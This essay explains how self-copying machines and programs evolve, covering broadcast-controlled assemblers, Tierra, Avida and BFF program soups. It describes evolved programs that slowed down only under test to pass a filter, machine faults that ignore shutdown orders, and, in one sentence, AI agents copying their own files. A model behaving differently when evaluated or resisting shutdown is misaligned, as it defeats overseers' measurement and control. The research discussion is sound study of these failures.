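Nobody has built an assembler of this kind, but Freitas and Merkle worked out one design in some detail. It takes in acetylene for carbon and builds with two small manipulators. Pressure pulses in the surrounding liquid, 10 million a second, bring it both power and instructions. If each pulse carried one bit, a billion-bit sequence would take 100 seconds to send.

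The idea also suits large machines. A NASA study of 1980 considered a self-replicating lunar factory that would get the information it needed from Earth, and the Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech, Part 3* proposes that people on Earth keep "genetic control" of all self-replicating machines in space. (The institute is a nonprofit organisation that promotes nanotechnology.)

Freitas and Merkle claim three advantages for the design. The part that reproduces is smaller and simpler, operators can quickly redirect it to build something new, and it is "inherently safe" because it can do nothing on its own. This last advantage lets operators limit the number of machines, since switching off the transmitter stops copying whether or not the machines have changed. Showing that the machines will not change requires a separate argument, so Freitas and Merkle list broadcast control and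 an inability to evolve as separate requirements for a safe design.

### Selection without inheritance

If a machine receives one instruction wrongly, it may build a machine with a bent strut, but that second machine will receive the correct instructions and build its own copy with a straight strut. In the lunar example, new errors arose in 0.3% of tape copies, and because machines passed them on, 2.6% of the population had errors after 13 generations. If 0.3% of broadcast machines came out faulty in each cycle and the faults did not affect what they built, the faulty share would stay at 0.3%.

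The Price equation shows what happens when the difference between machines also affects how many copies they make. Take the basic example again, in which 50 machines with a trait leave three copies each and 50 without it leave one. Now let the transmitter determine which new machines get the trait, and let it give the trait to half of them, whichever machine does the building:

- The 50 machines with the trait build 150 machines, of which 75 have the trait.
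- The 50 machines without it build 50 machines, of which 25 have the trait.

Of the 200 new machines, 100 have the trait, so its share is still 50%.

The selection term is +25 points, as before. In the transmission term, a trait-bearer has a trait value of 1 and its copies average 0.5, so Δq is −0.5, and z is 3. For the other machines, Δq is +0.5 and z is 1. The average of z × Δq is (−1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = −0.5. Dividing by the average number of copies, 2, gives −0.25, so transmission removes the 25 points that selection adds.

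A larger advantage would not change the result. If trait-bearers left 1,000 copies each, selection would add 49.9 points and transmission would remove 49.9. The numbers in the main example match those for the coin-toss trait, which copies did not inherit either. But a transmitter's operators can also set the odds, so they determine the trait's share in the next generation regardless of which machines built the most copies. If they give the trait to 10% of new machines, its share is 10%, with selection adding 25 points and transmission removing 65.

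A trait can still become common among the machines in use if it makes them last longer. If half of all new machines have the trait and it doubles their working life, two thirds of the machines in a population of constant size will have it. The share then stays at two thirds because new machines are no more likely to have the trait than before. This kind of selection affects only how long existing machines remain in use, so its effects do not accumulate.

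The argument requires that every machine receive the same instructions, or at least that the instructions be chosen without regard to which machine will follow them. Otherwise, selection can occur even when the instructions come from outside. For example, a machine might carry a 20-bit catalogue number, which can distinguish about a million designs. It might copy this number into each machine it builds and receive the plans listed under it. Each machine would then pass its design to its descendants, although no machine contained a description of itself, and the designs that multiplied fastest would take over. A copying error could switch a lineage to another design in the catalogue, but not to one outside it.

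### Designed machines and small changes

In 1989 the engineer K. Eric Drexler's paper *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems: Contrasts in Evolutionary Capacity* gave a different reason to expect that self-copying machines would not evolve, one that applies even to machines that carry their own description. According to his short summary, reprinted on the blog Futurismic, something that evolves has to keep working and stay competitive after each of many small, uncoordinated structural changes. Organisms meet this condition, and it shapes how they are organised and how they develop. Designed machines generally do not meet it and do not need to, because a designer can change many parts at once, and a half-finished design that would never run may still be useful as an idea.

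The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* gives the example of replacing a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one, which also requires new fittings, valves and supports, perhaps ten changes in all. Any one of these changes alone leaves parts that do not fit. If each has one chance in a million of occurring in a given copy, the chance that all ten occur together is one in 10^60. Drexler concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a molecular replicator capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

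The Foresight Institute's comment also raises a problem for this argument. Mutations occur in the description, so a machine's ability to evolve depends on whether small changes there can lead from one workable design to another. If a compressed description gave the pipe's diameter once, and the building process worked out the fittings from it, a single mutation could widen the pipe and its fittings together. A rigid machine that carried and copied such a description could then evolve, so brittleness depends on how the design is encoded as well as on the machine itself.

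Coding can also make machines more brittle. The Foresight Institute and others drew up safety guidelines in 1999 and 2000, reproduced by Freitas and Merkle, which recommend that any replicator carrying its own plans encrypt them so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. The error then causes many uncoordinated changes, rather than the many coordinated changes it would cause in a compressed description. Some common ciphers don't provide this protection, because one wrong bit in the encrypted text produces only one wrong bit in the decoded plan.

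Calcott (2014) thinks that simple examples from mechanical engineering have had too much influence on comparisons between engineering and evolution. These examples mainly show how well a design works now, and reveal little about how complex systems change over time. Software engineers constantly make small changes to large systems. This is a fair objection to the idea that designed things are brittle by nature, but it weakens Drexler's conclusion less, because random copying errors, unlike a programmer's edits to a module, are not deliberately chosen or checked to make sure the rest of the system still works.

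The design method also affects how easily a replicator can evolve. Freitas and Merkle point out that a design evolved by computer reached its present form through a series of small workable changes, so further small changes may well work too. This makes the method a poor choice for engineers who want a replicator that cannot evolve.

Even a very brittle design may not be safe in large enough numbers. If 0.3% of copies contain an error and one error in a billion produces a machine that works and reproduces, the expected number of such mutants is about 0.000005 among the 1.6 million lunar machines, but 3,000 among a quadrillion microscopic assemblers. Brittleness alone would be enough for the lunar factory but not for the assemblers, which is a reason not to give the assemblers a description they could miscopy.

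### Defects that bypass the instructions

Both arguments assume that everything a machine passes on is in its instructions. But Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher whom Freitas and Merkle quote, suggested that an error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, "even with an unchanged blueprint". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, compared this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other copies of the protein misfold in the same way without any DNA mutation. He imagined a lever arm with a flaw that does not break it but reappears in every lever arm it helps to make.

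For example, an arm that is 1% too long makes every movement 1% too large, so everything it builds is 1% too large, including the next arm. The instructions are correct and the machines follow them correctly, but offspring still inherit their parents' arm length. Molecular machines may be less prone to this fault because atoms bond at definite sites, so an arm that is slightly out of place will usually still put an atom where it belongs. An inherited defect in these machines would have to be more like Yudkowsky's lever, where one misplaced group of atoms leads to the same misplacement in the next machine.

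Most defects would slow a machine down or stop it, and these defects would die out. The dangerous defects make a machine build more copies. Suppose a sound machine builds one machine per cycle, a defective one builds 1.2 on average, and all machines keep working. If 90% of the machines built by defective ones inherit the defect, each defective machine adds 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 defective machines per cycle.

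| Type of machine | New machines of the same type per cycle | Growth factor per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Defective, 90% inherit the defect | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| Defective, 80% inherit the defect | 0.96 | 1.96 |

If 90% of copies inherit the defect, the defective type gains 4% on the sound type in each cycle, which compounds to a factor of about 50 over 100 cycles. A defect that starts in one machine in a million is then present in about 50 in a million. If 80% of copies inherit it, the defective type falls to about an eighth of its original share over the same period. The defect spreads only above the error threshold, sF > 1, where F is the fraction of copies that inherit it. Here s is 1.2, so F must be more than 83%.

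The fiftyfold gain applies only while the defect is rare. Defective machines also build some sound ones, and these matter more as the defect becomes common, so the defective share levels off at (1.08 − 1) / (1.2 − 1), or 40%. The defect would take about 300 cycles to spread from one machine in a million to one in ten. No population could double that many times, since 100 doublings would turn one machine into about 10^30, so the defect could spread for that long only if operators kept removing machines. Removing machines at random does not affect the comparison between the types, but destroying the whole population every 20 cycles and restarting from a verified original does, because a defect only about doubles its share before it is eliminated.

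Broadcasting also limits how much a defect can increase a machine's output. Every machine receives each instruction at the same moment, so none can finish a build faster than the others, and a defective machine can build more only by failing less often. If sound machines complete five builds for every six broadcasts and defective ones complete all six, the defective machines build 1.2 times as many, as in the example. But if sound machines complete 99% of their builds, even a defective machine that never fails builds only about 1% more, and the defect dies out unless more than 99% of copies inherit it. In general, a defect of this kind can spread only if copies inherit it more reliably than sound machines complete their builds.

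A defect that makes machines last longer is not subject to this limit. One example is a fault that stops a machine from responding to shutdown orders but not to build orders. If the fault also reappeared in the machine's offspring, each shutdown order would leave only faulty machines running. Operators would do better to cut off power or raw material than to rely on a shutdown signal.

Phoenix and Yudkowsky are right that an external description does not rule out inheritance, but their examples are far from open-ended evolution. In Taylor's terms, such heredity is probably limited, because it includes only faults that happen to reproduce themselves through the building process, and an arm's length can hold far less information than a tape. Yudkowsky proposes auditing a design in advance by listing the probable small faults and checking whether any of them leads to a different machine that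 still works. For broadcast machines, the audit should also cover which faults reappear in the next machine.

### Competition between instruction streams

Freitas and Merkle note that living cells also use a broadcast architecture. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends out RNA messages, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins. A damaged ribosome does not pass on its damage, because the cell makes new ribosomes from the instructions in its DNA. Ribosomes have still evolved, because cells occasionally make errors when copying those instructions, and cells with better ribosomes leave more descendants. The broadcast prevents ribosomes from evolving independently, so selection acts on the DNA.

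Ribosomes also build viral proteins when a virus brings its own genetic instructions into the cell. Some viruses, such as poliovirus, largely stop the ribosomes from using the cell's own messages. Since viruses evolve, the cell is a real example of instruction streams that evolve by competing for machines that do not evolve.

The same could happen among assemblers if several transmitters operated in one place. Suppose there are two streams, A and B, and each new machine has a receiver tuned to the stream under which it was built. Machines under A spend all their time building more machines, so their number doubles each cycle. Machines under B spend half their time on useful products and build only half as many machines, so their number grows by a factor of 1.5. Starting from equal numbers, A has about 18 times as many machines as B after ten cycles. If raw material is limited, the machines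 that make useful products may end up with hardly any of it.

With only two fixed streams, nothing more happens once A has taken over. For streams to evolve, someone or something must copy them with changes, and the copies must then compete. Operators might do this by copying a rival's successful sequence and adjusting it. Encryption makes streams harder to steal, and receivers that accept only messages with the right key are harder to capture. Freitas and Merkle include a note on the Foresight guidelines by Freeman Dyson, who was struck by this use of encryption against hijacking and asked whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses.

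Selection can also return with a single transmitter if its operators respond to how many machines each type builds. In the Price example, the operators gave the trait to half of all new machines in every generation. Suppose they instead count the new machines and match the proportion that receive the trait to the proportion that trait-bearers built. Trait-bearers built 150 of the 200 machines, so the operators give the trait to 75% of the new ones. In the following generation trait-bearers build 90%, and the operators raise the share to 90%. The trait spreads exactly as it did when machines inherited it, and the transmission term is zero, although the inheritance runs through the operators' records and no machine passes anything to the machines it builds.

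In the broadcast design, the operators select among variants as a breeder does, and the result depends on what they count. They will favour designs that copy quickly if they count machines, or designs that make good products if they count those. They might also hand the task to a program that tries variations of the broadcast and keeps whichever scores highest. No person would then examine each change, and the machines would acquire whatever features raised the score, including ones that nobody had in mind when choosing how to score them.

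Brittleness prevents gradual improvement through random, uncoordinated errors, but it does not protect against deliberate changes to the instructions. An editor can change parts that depend on each other in the same revision, such as widening a pipe and replacing its fittings. Drexler's summary notes that design allows machines to change more freely than organisms do. A broadcast also delivers each revision, good or bad, to every machine at once, so a population that cannot evolve by itself may still change completely between one cycle and the next.

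### Supplying, correcting and selecting

In the broadcast design, by definition, an outside source supplies the information from which machines are built. The source may also correct errors or decide which machines get copied. These two functions have different effects on the defect that gives machines 1.2 offspring per cycle and that 90% of those offspring inherit.

| What the outside source does | Growth factor of defective machines | Result, with sound machines at 2.00 |
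|---|---|---|
| Supplies the same instructions to all machines | 2.08 | The defect spreads |
| Also corrects, by inspecting new machines and scrapping one in ten of the defective ones | 1.97 | The defect declines |
| Also decides who is copied, by allowing every machine exactly one offspring per cycle | 1.90 | The defect declines |

The inspection in this example misses 90% of the defective machines and is still good enough, because the defect gives them only a small advantage. But correction has to reach the place where the inherited information is. If an arm is 1% too long, checking every instruction against a master copy would not correct it, and an inspector would have to measure the arm.

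Operators who control copying can remove the defective machines' advantage by giving every machine an equal quota, but they would increase it if they gave more raw material to the machines that had built the most. In the lunar design, machines carry their own description and correct it themselves, while people on Earth limit their numbers by rationing salt. Broadcast machines get their description from outside, and defects in the machines themselves go uncorrected unless someone inspects them. An AI agent that copies its own files but relies on a model hosted by a company combines features of both designs. It carries part of what its copies need, and the company supplies the rest and can change it or cut it off.

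People can redesign a broadcast machine so that it no longer depends on the source. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the machinery to build another like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to interpret them. He warns that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, turn other systems into autonomous replicators. A random fault is unlikely to give a machine a complete set of plans, but the broadcast could, since it can direct the machines to build almost anything, including a memory that records the building sequence and a transmitter that repeats it. Encryption alone would not prevent this, because a receiver will respond to a recording of an encrypted message as it did to the original, unless it is built to reject old messages.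 If the machines then copied the memory, its contents and the transmitter along with themselves, they would carry their own description and pass any errors in copying it to their descendants.

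## Self-copying programs in a computer: Tierra, Avida and random program soups

Engineers have yet to build a physical machine that copies itself and also evolves to any significant degree, according to *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of the history that includes *From Idea to Reality*. Programmers achieved both in software around 1990, because a program needs only memory and processing time to copy itself. The computer executes the program's instructions, and the program can also read those instructions as data and copy them. The code therefore has both of the uses that von Neumann gave to his tape, so the program doesn't need a separate one.

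Researchers can save every variant of a self-copying program that appears, repeat a run with different random numbers, or undo a single mutation to see what it did. They also design the world in which the programs run, so a striking result may come more from that design than from selection, and each experiment needs checking for what its designer supplied.

### Tierra's ancestor and its world

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote one program that could copy itself and ran it in a simulated computer called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explained that he wanted to avoid the fitness scores that most earlier simulations of evolution relied on. Programs in Tierra get no score and have to copy themselves.

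Ray had three reasons for using a simulated computer. The first was safety, since a program that runs only on a simulated machine is harmless data to the real one. He also did not want to tie his system to hardware that would soon be obsolete, and a simulated computer is easy to move to a new machine. Finally, almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that does not work. Ray designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions, each stored in five bits. Five bits have exactly 32 possible patterns, so a flipped bit always yields another valid instruction. Instead of a numbered address, a jump instruction carries a short pattern, and the computer searches for the nearest matching pattern in memory, much as a protein binds to whatever nearby molecule has the right shape.

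The ancestor is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and its end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It asks for a block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own, and goes back to step 2.

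The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813.

The memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. A program can write only to its own block and the block where it is building a copy, but it can read and execute code anywhere. Ray's simulated operating system controls everything else that affects how many copies a program leaves.

The "slicer" gives each program a turn on the processor. Ray could make the turns equal, which favours short programs because they have less to copy. He could also give longer programs longer turns, either just enough to cancel that advantage or enough to reverse it.

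The "reaper" removes programs once the memory is about 80% full. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the one at the top. A program moves up when one of its instructions fails, and it can move down by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. Old and faulty programs therefore tend to be removed first. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper, there would be no room for anything else to be born.

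Mutations come from random bit flips. One bit in memory flips for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and another flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contain a copying error. The processors also occasionally make mistakes, such as adding two when the instruction was to add one.

### Parasites that run a neighbour's code

Ray described a single mutation that produces a parasite. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the pattern 1100, and the program ends with the pattern 1110. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 makes the first pattern identical to the second. The mutant then finds an "end" halfway along, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and copies only that many, so its offspring have no copying routine.

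Such a program cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls for a copying routine, the computer searches outwards through memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If a full-length program lies within that distance, the short program runs that program's routine. The routine copies the program whose position and length are stored in the calling processor, so it makes another short program. These parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

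The parasite carries a description of itself but uses its host's machinery to copy it, as a virus does. It only reads the host's code, so it does the host no direct harm. The two still compete for memory, and when all programs get equal turns to run, the parasite has an advantage because it is shorter.

That advantage depends on how common hosts are. If copying time is proportional to length, a parasite that always finds a host makes 80/45, or about 1.8, copies for each copy a host makes. If five neighbours are within reach and a share p of all programs are hosts, the chance that at least one of the five is a host is 1 − (1 − p)^5.

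| Hosts as a share of all programs | Chance that a parasite has a host within reach | Parasite copies per host copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 76% | 1.4 |
| 15% | 56% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.4 |

In this example, parasites gain on hosts as long as hosts make up more than about 15% of the population, and lose ground when hosts are rarer. The real penalty is harsher than in the example, because each failed search counts as an error and moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. As parasites die off, hosts recover, and the parasites can spread again. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

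Expected fitness in Tierra thus depends on the other programs as well as on the slicer and the reaper. A parasite that leaves 1.7 copies for every host copy cannot sustain that rate, because as it spreads it displaces the hosts it needs to reproduce. Any forecast that extends an early growth rate can be wrong for the same reason.

Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, which soon vanished when Ray put them together. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live alongside one of these resistant types. Other programs became "hyper-parasites" that exploited parasites. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the position and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

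After hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, Ray found 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only when similar programs lay next to them in memory. Neighbors passed control of the processor back and forth. Later, 27-instruction programs appeared between them and captured control as it passed.

Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths in a soup with mutation switched off, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with one parasite added, 15 of the 20 host lengths survived, as did the parasite.

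Ray did not write any parasites or reward programs for becoming parasites, so their appearance can be attributed to selection. But his design made them possible by letting programs find one another's code by pattern and execute it. The way he allotted turns to run also determined whether programs evolved to be shorter or longer. Equal turns produced many small programs, while turns that favoured long programs once led to code of more than 23,000 instructions.

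Evolution in Tierra was more limited than Ray's phrase "open-ended evolution" suggests. Two populations died out after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the mutation rate stayed the same. With one error per 1,000 instructions copied, the chance of a flawless copy is 92% for a program of 80 instructions but 37% for one of 1,000, so these populations may well have crossed the error threshold. More generally, *More Recent Developments* reports that artificial evolving systems start with a burst of novelty and then stop producing anything new.

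### Avida's measure of fitness

Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written ancestor, but its programs can get extra processing time by doing computations. Each program has its own processor and occupies one cell of a grid. A finished copy goes into a neighbouring cell or the parent's cell and replaces whatever is there, so the population stays constant.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a grid of 3,600 cells and an ancestor of 50 instructions. Only 15 instructions were needed for efficient copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new code. Mutations changed, inserted or deleted instructions about 0.225 times per copy of the ancestor, on average.

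A program's expected rate of reproduction in this experiment is

fitness = (length / instructions executed per copy) × merit

Length appears because Avida gives longer programs proportionally more processing time, so that they don't lose merely because they have more to copy. Merit starts at 1. Each of nine logic operations multiplies it by a fixed factor the first time a program performs the operation correctly. The simplest two double it, and the hardest, EQU, multiplies it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ.

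The ancestor executes 189 instructions per copy and performs no operations, so its fitness is 50/189 × 1, or about 0.26. A mutant of the same length might take twice as many instructions to copy itself but perform EQU. Its fitness would then be 50/378 × 32, or about 4.2, 16 times the ancestor's. A program that performed all nine operations would have a merit of 2^25, or about 34 million.

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) call selection in Avida implicit because faster replicators leave more offspring without anyone choosing them. This is true of the copying, but researchers act partly as breeders when they decide which computations earn processing time, much as a farmer might feed some animals better than others and leave them to breed on their own. Merit therefore works like an ordinary fitness score, except that a program with enormous merit leaves no copies if a mutation has broken its copying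 loop.

### How a complex function evolved

Lenski and colleagues wanted to know whether selection could build a function that no single mutation could produce. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, "nand", which outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five nands in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions, not counting any code for copying.

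They ran 50 populations for about 16,000 ancestral generations each. EQU evolved in 23. They then changed the rewards.

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and the simpler operations, except for one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had, if anything, more chances to evolve it, since they went through an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when every operation was rewarded. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and a search without rewards for partial success covers almost none of them. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, removing the simpler rewards lowered the continuity of the fitness landscape.

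In one population, Lenski and colleagues followed the line of descent from the ancestor to the final dominant type. EQU appeared in the 111th mutated program in the line. It had 60 instructions, and EQU stopped working if any one of 35 of them was disabled. A single mutation completed EQU, but nearly all the other instructions EQU needed were already in place, many of them as parts of simpler operations.

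The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut fitness by more than half, because it disabled one of the simplest rewarded operations. Only two programs carried the damaged code. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it. Selection had not favoured the harmful mutation, and the lineage survived by luck until the next mutation made the change valuable.

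Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could evolve through simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory says complex features arise in exactly this way. This is a sound defence of Darwin's theory, but for predicting what selection will do to other software, it matters how much the result depended on the rewards. The researchers chose the nine operations and set the reward for each, and the code to perform them evolved through selection. When the simpler operations were not rewarded, the same mutations and the same amount of copying did not produce the complex function.

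### When slower programs win

In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues, including Lenski and Ofria, used Avida to show that a program can outcompete one that copies itself faster if the mutation rate is high enough. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation one. The researchers then had the two dominant programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program gained the advantage as the mutation rate rose.

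The researchers called this result "survival of the flattest". Caltech explains it with a landscape in which height represents copying speed. The fast program sits on a high, narrow peak, so nearly any mutation makes its offspring copy much more slowly. The slow program sits on a low, broad peak, where mutated offspring mostly copy about as fast as their parent.

Suppose the fast type makes 2.0 copies per generation, of which 40% are sound, meaning that they work as well as the parent even if they differ from it. The slow type makes 1.2 copies, of which 90% are sound:

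- fast type: 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.80 sound copies
- slow type: 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 sound copies

The ratio of the slow type to the fast one grows by a factor of 1.35 each generation. If they start in equal numbers, the slow type outnumbers the fast one by about 20 to one after ten generations.

At lower mutation rates the order reverses. If mutations occur independently, doubling the rate squares the chance of a sound copy, and halving the rate changes that chance to its square root.

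| Mutation rate | Sound copies, fast type | Sound copies, slow type |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the rate in the example | 1.59 | 1.17 |
| Half | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| The rate in the example | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Double | 0.32 | 0.97 |

The switch happens at about 63% of the example's rate. These figures exclude any offspring of damaged copies, an omission that would matter if the damage were slight.

Counting copies after one generation would rank the fast type first at every mutation rate. Predicting which type will prevail requires counting only the copies that can themselves make working copies, or following the lineages for several generations. The winner is also a group of similar programs rather than one exact program, since a type on a flat peak persists as slightly different variants that keep mutating into one another.

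### Programs that copied slowly only under test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, ran into a different problem while studying tolerance to mutations. He wanted tolerance to evolve without any increase in copying speed, so he tried to remove every mutation that made a program copy itself faster. Joel Lehman and colleagues later included the result in a collection of surprises from digital evolution.

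Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This should have prevented copying speeds in the population from increasing, and at first it did, but later the speeds began to climb.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the inputs in the main population varied. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received the test's numbers. The system let them through because they seemed not to reproduce, and they then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

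Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some programs now performed the rewarded computations only some of the time, depending on the inputs. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test and could still gain extra processing time afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking speeds along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

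Programs can evolve this behaviour without representing the test or having any aim. Because the system deleted every mutant that was fast in the test, the only mutants left to multiply quickly in the main environment were those that were slow in the test. Suppose one faster mutant in a million is slow in the test. The system deletes the other 999,999, and the survivor then spreads because of its speed. Its offspring inherit both the speed and the response to the test inputs, since both are in the code. This was possible because the test differed from the main environment in some way that could affect the programs' behaviour, and because speed was still an advantage outside the test.

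Selection here worked against what Ofria wanted. His rule acted on a program's measured speed, but the number of copies in the main population still depended on actual speed there. A designer who deletes programs based on a measurement selects for programs that measure well, which favors the intended trait only as far as the measurement is accurate.

### Soups that start from random code

Tierra and Avida begin with a program that a person wrote to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, left this program out. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each and repeated three steps:

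1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
2. Execute the resulting 128 bytes as one program, which may overwrite any part of itself.
3. Cut the result in half and put both halves back in the soup.

The main experiments used BFF, a language adapted from Brainfuck, which is a deliberately minimal programming language. BFF's ten instructions move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat code in a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed.

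The number of programs in the soup is fixed, so a program can multiply only by overwriting others. When a self-copying program S interacts with any partner F, it replaces F with a copy of itself, so S + F becomes S + S. The researchers don't score programs or reward them for performing computations.

One replicator from these experiments has a loop of five instructions. They open the loop, move the writing head one place, copy a byte, move the reading head one place, and go back to the start. The two heads move in opposite directions, so the copy is reversed, but it works just as well because the replicator is a palindrome.

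Replicators are hard to recognise directly, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore looked for signs that one had taken over. Their main measure, "high-order entropy", compares how varied the individual bytes are with how far a compression program can shrink the whole soup:

high-order entropy = entropy of single bytes − compressed size in bits per byte

In a random soup, every byte value is equally common, so the entropy is 8 bits per byte. Compression saves nothing, so the measure is 8 − 8 = 0. If the soup instead consists of copies of one program whose 64 bytes all differ, the entropy of single bytes is 6 bits. The compressed size per byte is close to zero because the compressor can store the program once and refer back to it, so the measure is close to 6. The researchers counted a run as having made the transition when the measure reached 1.

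They also gave each of the roughly 8 million bytes in a starting soup a label, which stayed with the byte whenever a program copied it. The number of different labels slowly fell to about 3 million in runs without a transition, but dropped suddenly in runs with one, as copies of a few bytes filled the soup. In one run, they used the labels to trace the first replicator to the exact program in which it had formed, after about 2,355 rounds of interaction.

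| Starting soup | Rounds | Runs that went through a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random plus one hand-written replicator, with mutation | 128 | 22% |

Few of the replicators could have been present at the start; otherwise, many more of the short runs would have gone through a transition. The runs without mutation show that programs can produce all the necessary variation by rewriting themselves and one another.

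Much depends on chance. Even a working replicator took over within 128 rounds in only about one run in five (last row). About half the time, a lone replicator is the second program in its pair, and the first program's code may destroy it before it makes any copies. A replicator with high expected fitness can therefore end up with a realised fitness of zero after one unlucky pairing.

### Does interaction find replicators faster than chance?

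Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, and that random starting code and random mutation matter much less. Two years later, a Google team that included two of the same researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, cast doubt on this in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). Vassilis Papadopoulos had pointed out to them that random search finds replicators quickly. The team noted that the earlier measure detects a replicator only after it has spread, so it cannot separate the replicator's first appearance from its later success.

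They built a direct test for replication. It runs a candidate with a partner made of random bytes, then runs the copy with a new random partner, and repeats this for five generations. Several independent chains start from the same candidate, which counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes keep reappearing in the same positions across the chains.

With this test, the soup produced its first replicator after an average of 5 million tested programs. Knierim and colleagues compared the soup with two procedures in which programs never interact. One writes completely new random programs, and the other changes about one byte in 100 at each step, close to the rate of change in the soup.

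| How the random bytes are chosen | Tests per replicator, new programs | Tests per replicator, changing one byte in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| With the frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half inactive bytes | 0.45 million | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 0.094 million | 0.99 million |

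New programs do better than the soup's 5 million in three of the four rows. Knierim and colleagues put the advantage in the last row at about 25 times, but it is about 53 times by their own count of programs tested. The value 64 helps because it can start the two heads exactly one program length apart, so a copy lands in the right place.

The choice of bytes matters so much because instructions are rare in random code. Ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, so a random 64-byte program contains 2.5 instructions on average, and the copying loop described above needs five. If half the bytes are instructions, the average is 32.

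Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF finds replicators no better than well-tuned random mutation does. The right-hand column supports a narrower claim. When mutation changes as few bytes as the soup does and all byte values are equally likely, it needs 88 times as many tests as the soup. With the soup's own byte frequencies, it still needs nearly four times as many. Mutation needs fewer tests than the soup only with a mix of bytes that people chose because they knew which ones do something. So interaction helps a search that starts from uniform noise, partly by making useful bytes more common, but a person who knows the language can give the same help with one simple rule.

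Programs that only mutate on their own can never take over the soup, however many replicators appear among them. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled any interaction that assembled long histories of copied pieces into new combinations. Replicators still appeared, at worst somewhat later under all but the strictest limits, but they no longer took over. Selection explains how replicators take over, but the first one must arise another way, through interaction or chance.

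### What the instruction set supplies

Self-copying programs have also been found by chance outside BFF. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) compares the soups with earlier work by the computer scientist John Koza, who found that random search could produce self-replicating programs in Lisp. It contrasts both with the grids of von Neumann and Langton, where the local rule is comparatively simple and the replicator's layout contains the constructor. BFF provides an instruction that copies a byte, so a replicator needs little more than a loop around it.

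Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried other languages, and the results varied with how short a replicator could be. In their version of Forth, a language that keeps its working data in a stack, a replicator can be one byte long, because a single instruction can copy itself into the partner program. Almost every run went through a transition within 1,000 rounds. Programs that copied their entire length soon followed, building on the one-byte version.

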